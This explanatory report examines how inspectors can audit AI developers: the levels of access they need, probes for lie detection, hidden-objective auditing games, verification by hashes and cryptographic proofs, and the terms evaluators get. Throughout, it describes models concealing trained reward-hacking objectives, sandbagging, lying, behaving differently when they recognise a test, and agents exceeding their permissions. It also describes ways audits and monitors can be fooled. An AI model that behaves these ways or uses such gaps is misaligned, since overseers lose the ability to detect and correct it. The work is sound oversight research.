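After choosing a question for its expert, an overseer has to decide how much access to the model the expert gets. Developers tend to prefer offering an API, which reveals the fewest secrets. When Google lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

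*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) called that claim unsubstantiated and argued the reverse. As far as the public knew at the time, outside testers of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read short summaries of how the models worked.

### The dispute over black-box access

Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A tester with black-box access can therefore find faults by triggering them but can't rule out others. Casper and colleagues add that such a tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it that someone could switch off. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

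With white-box access, a tester can compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would change the output. Gradients help the tester find harmful prompts much faster than trial and error. The tester can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it regains dangerous abilities it had learned not to show.

A model's activations can provide evidence that its answers can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' politics. Finding no flattery in its answers to hundreds of political questions would prove little. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, because a model can't pander to political views that its activations don't encode. However, a better classifier might still detect them.

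Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system, works however the developer built it, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They also argued that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test.

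The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need stronger access, and ask which ones.

### Measuring what access is worth

Cen returned to that question two years later with two other researchers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the argument over access had overlooked two other things auditors need, data and computing power. They built an artificial auditor, a small neural network called a probe, and trained it repeatedly with different amounts of each resource:

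- Access is how much of the model's working the probe sees. A model computes in layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. The probe starts with the final answer, then gets the numerical scores behind it, then the activations of the hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output.
- Data is the number of queries the probe can learn from, each with the model's response.
- Computing power is the size of the probe, from about 500 parameters to 200,000.

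The researchers ran every combination 64 times and scored the probe on cases it wasn't trained on. They could score it because they knew the right answers, which a real inspector wouldn't.

In the first task, the probe estimated fairness gaps in 1,650 small classifiers. A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, so a model that approves 60% of one group's loans and 45% of another's has a gap of 0.15. A bigger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

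Access to weights and internals matters little when an auditor is comparing a model's approval rates for two groups, because the difference can be measured from outputs alone. If the model approves about half of each group, 100 queries, split evenly between the groups, give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, the standard error falls to 1 point.

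The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer may report the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

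With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, probably because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers discard. With all of these, the probe averaged about 0.69, which is still unreliable, though the average includes runs with one query per model, where none of the additions helped. More data made little difference beyond about 100 queries per model.

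An inspector's access therefore determines whether they can catch this kind of manipulation. But the experiment assumes that the developer passes on genuine activations from the wrong input. Forging activations would be harder than changing an answer, but an inspector would still need proof that the activations came from the real model.

The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to identify the lies. Access to one hidden layer, the closest to the output of those used in the experiment, raised the average score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25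 times bigger added at most 0.035.

An inspector who wants to detect lies of this kind could therefore ask for the activations of a single layer, which a developer might grant more readily than the full set.

### An exchange rate between data and access

More data may compensate for less access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues found that thirty times as much data almost made up for lacking access to one hidden layer when detecting lies. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

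The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts without hidden layers did slightly better than 100 with one, so access to a hidden layer helped about as much as a tenfold increase in data. On Gemma, it helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase. On Qwen, no amount of data tested came close to replacing it. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of Mistral alone would ask for too little access from the developer of a model like Qwen.

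In all these scores without hidden layers, the probe sees the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply. With the text alone, 3,000 transcripts gave an average of only 0.86. Word probabilities are easy for an inspector to request.

The probes do much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and all the available data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the other tests, someone who says they want to build a weapon asks a multiple-choice question, and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer. This closely resembles sandbagging, which a safety inspector would most want to catch. Even with full access and data, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More access made them slightly worse on this test, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the lies they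 trained on.

Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks can't represent every audit. The classifiers in the first two had five inputs and 56 hidden neurons each, so the exact gains from each layer are unlikely to carry over to a leading model. Their measure also leaves out the computing power needed to run the inspected model and read its output.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Probes test for a fault that someone has already defined. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a fault without being told what it was. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model in an "auditing game".

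Three teams found the objective. Their methods included interpreting activations, manipulating prompts and analysing the fine-tuning data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* (2025). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

This does not prove that inspectors need white-box access, though it is often taken as proof. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the API team had a one-in-four chance of being that team. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data. A team that finds the incriminating documents by searching the data may not need to examine the model's activations at all.

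AI agents later replayed the game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. The interpretability tools led one agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed it. Anthropic had developed its agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

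### When black-box tools do better

A larger test gave a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They gave an AI investigator various tools and ten guesses about each model.

With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It removed the chat format, so that the target continued a piece of text, and used a second model to write many varied openings. A similar tool that forced the target to begin its reply with certain words reached 51.6%.

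White-box tools did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often gave false confessions, and the investigator wasted its time following them up. An inspector with only a week on site could lose time to false leads in the same way.

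An ordinary API may not offer the tools that performed best, so an inspector might have to ask for them. Access to these tools is still much easier to grant than access to weights, and on this evidence a developer has little excuse for refusing it.

*AuditBench* does not settle the dispute over access, though. Its investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller than the models an inspector could use now, and a more capable model might get more out of white-box tools. On the hardest type of model, no white-box or black-box tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

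It is also unclear how much these games reveal about real faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers implant the hidden behaviours through narrow training, and that tools that help find these may not help find behaviours that arise naturally. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An overseer could test an inspector's tools more fairly by copying a blind game at Anthropic, in which an auditor has to tell three sabotaging models from two harmless ones.

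### Can inspectors rely on interpretability tools?

In late 2026, inspectors can use interpretability tools to find leads, but shouldn't clear a model because the tools found nothing.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how, in 2023, researchers began to map "features", combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for concepts. By 2025 the maps had fallen well short of researchers' hopes. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used the maps to detect lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

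Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems, as they announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

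More encouragingly, Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company that also assesses models at OpenAI, estimated this autumn that about 90% of the neuron functions examined in one Qwen model had one main job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Even if the estimate is right, inspectors would need to know much more than what each neuron does to predict what the whole model will do.

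In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models with those in the originals helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. An inspector who wanted to do the same would need the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

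Shone and Dunlap also examined models that researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A black-box tester could see such a model fail an exam and wrongly report that the knowledge was gone.

Inspectors may soon need access to internals more than they do now, because models reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the raw reasoning was enough for much of METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, but it might not be enough to investigate a similar attack by a newer model.

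*AuditBench* includes a good example of how to use a lead. One group of targets criticised proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. When a feature map showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy, and it identified the behaviour in 8 runs. The map suggested where to look, and the model's own answers supplied the evidence. (The black-box tool that continues text did better still, with 15.)

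False alarms are another reason to confirm every lead. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the honest replies. The inspector would receive 9 lies and about 200 honest replies, and would have to check them all before reporting anything.

### What the weights leave out

An inspector with complete access to the weights could still miss most of what an overseer wants to know. The weights don't show which filters surround the model, what instructions it receives before each conversation, which tools it can use, or who is using it. Two companies could run identical weights even if one monitored its model carefully and the other didn't monitor it at all.

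No one can recover all of the training data from the weights. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. They cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse. Knowing that a developer paid a narrow group of people to rate its model's answers could help an inspector decide which social biases to test for.

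Internal test results save time, because an inspector can concentrate on what the developer hasn't tried. They also show what staff knew. A model's dangerous ability might surprise everyone at the developer, or managers might have read about it a month before release. The weights would be the same in both cases, but an overseer would treat the two developers very differently.

METR's 2026 visits support the case for this kind of access. Studying the model could not have revealed the software setting that led Anthropic to mislabel its agents' traffic. At OpenAI, the researchers reconstructed the attack without running the main model, but they would have needed it to test why the agents joined in.

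### The least access for each question

An overseer can limit the secrets at risk by granting only the access that a question requires. These are minimums for a developer that cooperates:

| Question | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Thousands of queries |
| Can customers get dangerous help from the product? | The product as customers use it, filters included |
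| What could a thief do with the model? | The model without its filters, and permission to fine-tune it |
| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | The scores behind the answers and activations from several layers |
| Does the model tell one known kind of lie? | One layer's activations and about 100 labelled examples, or, for some models, word probabilities and thousands of examples |
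| Does the model have a harmful habit that nobody has identified? | Tools that continue raw text or force the opening of a reply; if the model may be concealing the habit, also activations and training data |
| Does the model underperform on purpose? | Raw reasoning and permission to fine-tune, possibly with activations |
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training tasks, data and checkpoints |
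| Does the monitor cover every agent, and do staff act on its alarms? | Logs, software settings and interviews, without the weights |

Even the deepest access here doesn't require the inspector to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface but can't download it. In their comparison of auditing techniques, this allows everything full white-box access does except copying the model. The auditor could also develop a test on a mock version and then submit it to run on the real one.

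Such an interface is hard to build safely, since a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate values. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate. They also suggest that auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, where they can run unusual tests more freely with less risk of a leak. That arrangement is well suited to a single visiting expert.

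## How can an inspector know that the model and records are genuine and complete?

An expert in an AI developer's secure room sees whatever the developer's own computers display, whereas a factory inspector can open a machine and measure it. The company under inspection supplies the file labelled with the model's name, the list of transcripts and the tool for searching them.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether customers are using the model that a developer tested in March, and whether any of the company's own AI agents have exceeded their permissions since then. A neutral expert tests the model, reads a few hundred transcripts and finds nothing wrong. But the weights the expert tested might belong to a different version from the one customers use, the transcripts might leave out the worst cases, or another model might be running on machines that nobody mentioned. All of this could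 happen without bad faith, because a large company can easily lose track of its own files.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors can rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, their highest level of assurance. A visiting expert can't reach that level, but can make gaps much harder to overlook or hide.

### What 300 records can show

Suppose the developer has 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work, and 1,000 of them (1%) show an agent breaking a rule. An inspector draws 300 at random. Each has a 99% chance of showing no violation, so the chance that none of the 300 shows one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

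The size of the collection hardly matters. A sample of 300 works about as well for 10 million transcripts as for 100,000. Rarer violations, however, require a larger sample. If only one transcript in 1,000 shows a violation, a sample of 300 gives a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspector would have to read about 3,000 to raise that to 95%. The chance also falls if the inspector fails to recognise some violations. In the original example, an inspector who overlooks half of them has a 78% chance of finding one.

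All of this depends on drawing the transcripts at random. If the company picks the 300 transcripts, nobody can say how likely a bad one was to be among them, and 300 clean transcripts would be compatible with 1,000 violations or with 50,000. A company can leave out relevant records unintentionally, as OpenAI apparently did when its first keyword searches gave METR's researchers less than a third of the relevant activity.

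Four steps restore the guarantee:

1. The company fixes the full list of records before anyone knows which ones the inspector will read. It can do this by computing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the whole collection and giving it to the overseer. Changing any record afterwards would change the hash. If the company arranges the hashes in a tree, it can later show that one record out of 100,000 was in the collection by supplying about 17 other hashes.
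2. The inspector picks the records using random numbers that the company can't predict or influence. A draw of 300 has a 5% chance of missing every violation, so someone who could privately try 60 draws and keep the best would have a 95% chance of getting a clean one.
3. The company produces every record the inspector picked, in full. The inspector counts a missing record as a failure and doesn't accept a substitute.
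4. The inspector checks the list itself against some other source, since a random draw can't pick a record that was never on the list.

### Looking for records that aren't on the list

In the fourth step, the inspector randomly selects traces that agents have left outside their own transcripts, for example in network logs or in the schedule that assigns work to chips. The inspector then asks for the matching transcripts. If 10% of the transcripts are missing, checking 30 traces has a 96% chance of revealing at least one gap. METR's researchers used a message board in this way at OpenAI. The method works best when different people control the traces and the transcripts, because otherwise one administrator's mistake could remove the same events from both.

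The inspector can also check whether the records account for all the computing. A developer with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours available in a week. If its job records add up to 1.5 million, the inspector should ask what happened in the other 180,000. Repairs and idle time might explain them, but so might an undisclosed training run. This check works only for large jobs. A model running all week on eight chips uses 1,344 chip-hours, less than a tenth of a percent of the total, which would be too small a gap to notice.

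The chip records also belong to the company, so researchers are looking for physical evidence. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May 2026 meeting, describes early work on sensors that record a data centre's power use, which could show roughly what kind of work its chips are doing. The readings are noisy and coarse, but for that reason they reveal few secrets. They are also harder for the company to manipulate than its own reports.

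### A fingerprint of the weights

The inspector can check a model's identity by comparing the hash of its weights with one that the developer gave the overseer when it tested the model. Changing a single weight would almost certainly produce a different hash.

The check is quick. A machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second would take about 17 minutes to check 2 terabytes of weights.

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that anyone is using them. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and records its hash. In May it trains the model further and moves its customers to the new version. In June an inspector asks to check the model, and staff open the archived March file, whose hash matches the record. The inspector has confirmed that the archive holds the model the developer tested, but customers have been using a different one since May.

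The inspector should therefore compute the hash on randomly chosen machines that are serving customers. If 5% of these machines run a different version, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the program that computes the hash runs on the developer's equipment, so the inspector has to trust that it reads the weights the machine is actually using.

### Testing the answers that customers get

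Companies that resell access to AI models sometimes save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and explains that it is hard to detect for customers who can't see the weights.

TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed a test that uses only the text of the replies, plus a copy of the claimed model:

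1. The tester sends 200 requests and collects the replies.
2. The tester runs each reply through the claimed model to measure how surprising its words are, compared with what that model would normally write.
3. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow in the wording. The tester adjusts for this by finding the one setting that best fits the whole batch.
4. The tester counts the replies that still look very unusual. If there are more than honest settings would produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

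Testing one provider costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test almost never detected it, and its detection rate was only 7% even when the older version wrote a quarter of the replies.

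That failure matters for a safety inspection. A reseller might switch to a much cheaper model, which is fairly easy to detect. A developer is more likely to have switched customers to a close relative of the tested model, such as the same model after some extra training, and this may be the hardest switch for the test to detect.

Outsiders can't use *API-TAIL* on models like Claude or GPT, because they don't have the weights. An on-site inspector could use it by collecting replies through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer which one, and then scoring them in the secure room using the weights that match the recorded hash. This would connect those weights to the service that customers use, which the hash alone can't do.

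If the developer also provides its logs and random settings, the inspector can rerun logged requests on the recorded weights and check whether the answers match. This takes about as much computing as answering the requests did. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because identical requests can produce slightly different answers, partly because GPUs add numbers in varying order. *DiFR* (2025) describes one way to do this. It warns against checking only requests with the randomness switched off, because they may not represent the rest of the service. The inspector should sample real customer requests.

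Some methods compare the model's activations instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a match shows only that the text is consistent with the model, not that the model wrote it. Anyone with the weights could run a human-written sentence through the model and record the activations.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test in which the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other:

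1. The sealed area starts up, and the chip signs a statement of what software is inside. Both sides check it.
2. The developer sends in its weights and the auditor sends in the test questions and scoring program, all encrypted so that neither side sees the other's material.
3. The program runs the test and produces a score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
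5. When customers use the model later, it can run in another sealed area, which checks that its weights have the hash in the log. Each customer gets a signed statement with the answer.

The developer can't prepare the model for questions it has never seen, and nobody can change the score without being noticed. The method also helps when compression has changed a model's hash, because a sealed area can compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original.

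Schnabl and colleagues tested this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is tiny by current standards. The model produced fewer than two tokens a second. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. They expect a version running on GPUs designed for the purpose could cost about five times as much as normal use.

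Model size is still the main obstacle. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that the secure mode of these GPUs didn't work across several GPUs at once. The account of the AViD workshop says that in 2026 the technology was still generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The inspector also has to trust the company that made the chip and holds its signing keys. According to the same account, sealed areas offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. This is a serious weakness in an inspection, because the machine may well be in the developer's building. The overseer could supply the hardware or put it in a case that would reveal tampering.

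Even with perfect hardware, the signed score applies only to the weights the developer loaded. Without the fifth step, customers could be using different weights.

### Proving each answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI model, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that also lets it prove facts about the weights later.
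2. It answers a request and records the intermediate steps of the calculation.
3. It turns these steps into equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed weights.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary computer.

The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because random checks can replace most of the work. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a method that combines all the entries of the result into a single number, using a randomly chosen multiplier. It then calculates the same number from the two original tables, which takes far less work than multiplying them. If the result were wrong, the two numbers would almost certainly differ. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this reduces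 the work to be proved from about a billion multiplications to about 2 million.

The proofs have become much faster in the past year:

| System | Parameters in the model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| Wang's system | 671 billion | One component of the model | 5.4 hours |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |
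| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 1,000 tokens | 19 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, from 2024, and for the company Attestable. Wang used a desktop computer. VerInf's time comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

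FlashProve is an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Infobae says outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets.

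FlashProve can't yet prove which model produced a commercial service's answers. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It also works only with a modified model that calculates in whole numbers and always chooses the likeliest next word, whereas ordinary services use decimals and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that FlashProve's researchers scored 192 replies produced in the normal way, and none matched the modified model at every word. An honest company would therefore have to switch its customers to the modified model before it could prove its answers.

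Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured how much such a switch would reduce quality. The whole-number version of a Qwen model had the same most likely next word as the original 86% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Sable can prove longer replies than FlashProve can, but it doesn't fully hide the weights, which someone could reconstruct from about 19,000 proofs. That rules it out for a public service with secret weights, but an inspector who checked 300 answers would see only 300 proofs, which would cost about $19 at 6.4 cents each.

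In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid modifying the model. The developer runs it as usual, commits to a record of the whole calculation and then proves only a random sample of the steps. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, checking *k* steps catches it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for transcripts. Song's system checks 315 steps by default. A single honest draw would need far fewer, but Song assumes that a dishonest company could try a vast number of draws. With a random number supplied from outside and a looser limit on errors, the system needs 153 steps.

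But by default, Song's system accepts an answer even when just under half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. The proofs are also slow, even for small models. One for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 7.5 minutes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) describes a method that gives up still more certainty for speed. It reports that committing to a full calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The checker then opens a random path through the calculation, which reveals some of the model's weights. This would be unacceptable for public use, but might suit an inspector who is already allowed to see the weights.

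All these proofs concern a model's answers, and proving how a company trained the model is harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving one small training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a leading model takes a huge number of steps, so for now an inspector will have to rely on records to learn what happened in training.

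An inspector who can run the model on site doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs, because rerunning a sample of answers takes much less computation and works on the real model. The proofs would be more useful after the inspector leaves, because the overseer could use them to keep checking the service without access to the weights. But a proof covers only the answers it comes with, so it provides no information about another model in the same building or about whether the model that produced them is safe.

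### When the model recognises a test

Even the genuine model may behave differently in a test than it does with customers. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of noticing something artificial in about 13% of Anthropic's automated test scenarios. A model that suspects a test may follow its rules more strictly than usual. Inspectors can reduce this problem by using realistic tasks and reading a random sample of real conversations.

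### Checking with people

Hashes and proofs cannot help an inspector find a system that nobody has mentioned. The developer's employees know about it, so the inspector also needs ways to learn what they know.

The inspector should search the company's systems directly where possible. When staff run the searches, they choose where to look and which words to use, and the inspector sees only the results. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. They also recommend that the developer grant any other request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. The inspector can then list the refusals in the report, so that the overseer knows which areas nobody checked. If direct access to a system is too risky, the inspector can watch an engineer type the search and keep a copy of the exact wording, so that someone else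 can repeat it.

Interviews can uncover systems missing from the list. Suppose a company left an internal model off the list, and each employee who knows about it has a 10% chance of mentioning it in a private interview. Interviewing 20 of those employees gives an 88% chance that at least one will mention it, but interviewing three gives only a 27% chance. Interviews are therefore better at exposing things that many people know. The inspector should choose names from a staff list, because volunteers may be unusual and hard to find. METR got only one interview when Anthropic asked for volunteers. A manager in the room would make people's answers less candid and less independent of one another.

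The inspector should make some requests without warning. For instance, the inspector could ask to see every job running on the company's chips at that moment, copy the list so that the company can't revise it, and later compare it with the official records. Charnock and colleagues also suggest unannounced visits at times the evaluator chooses, though an inspector already in the building can get some of the same benefit from an unannounced request.

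At the end of the visit, a senior manager should sign a statement that lists the company's models, its main stores of records and anything it withheld, and confirms that the list is complete. The statement is weak evidence because the manager may be wrong or lying, but a personal penalty for false statements gives the manager a strong reason to ask staff what is missing before signing. The penalty must be large enough to influence the manager. South Korea's new inspection law, under which people can go to prison for deliberately destroying evidence, is a better example to follow than a fine that the company could pay on the manager's behalf.

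Finally, employees need a safe way to contact the overseer without going through the company. The law should protect them from dismissal and from lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements. The channel should stay open after the inspector leaves, since someone may realise only later that the inspector saw an incomplete set of records. The overseer shouldn't treat a tip as proof, because the employee could be mistaken or hold a grudge. When a tip names a particular model or set of logs, though, the next inspector can look for it even if it is missing from the list used for random sampling.

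## What access and publication terms have AI companies agreed to?

An inspector can search a developer's systems or interview its staff in private only if the terms of the visit allow it. So far, developers have mostly agreed on these terms with the evaluators they invite. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for evaluators who would work inside the company for weeks or months. These terms are the best guide to how much access a developer will grant voluntarily.

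### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in private talks, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

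Reuters relied on unnamed people who knew about the talks, and both companies qualified its account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

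Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" means anything the developer hasn't made public, the developer can block almost any finding, because the purpose of an inspection is to uncover such information.

More than 200 researchers have also signed a public letter of minimum conditions, which include protection from retaliation. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

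### Anthropic's three tiers

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company describes showing outside evaluators safety material that it can't make public, so that they can publish evidence and conclusions. How much they see and what they may publish depends on their tier:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
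2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public.
3. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

This lets Anthropic get to know an evaluator before trusting it with much. But a new evaluator who finds something alarming can't publish it without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decides who moves to a higher level. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. A regulator's expert who accepted these terms would probably start at the lowest level.

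Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, but may not share customer data, legally privileged material, or details of the models' architecture.

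Each exception has a reasonable purpose, but two could hide important evidence. Lawyers in South Korea already expect legal privilege to be companies' best defence against court inspections. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

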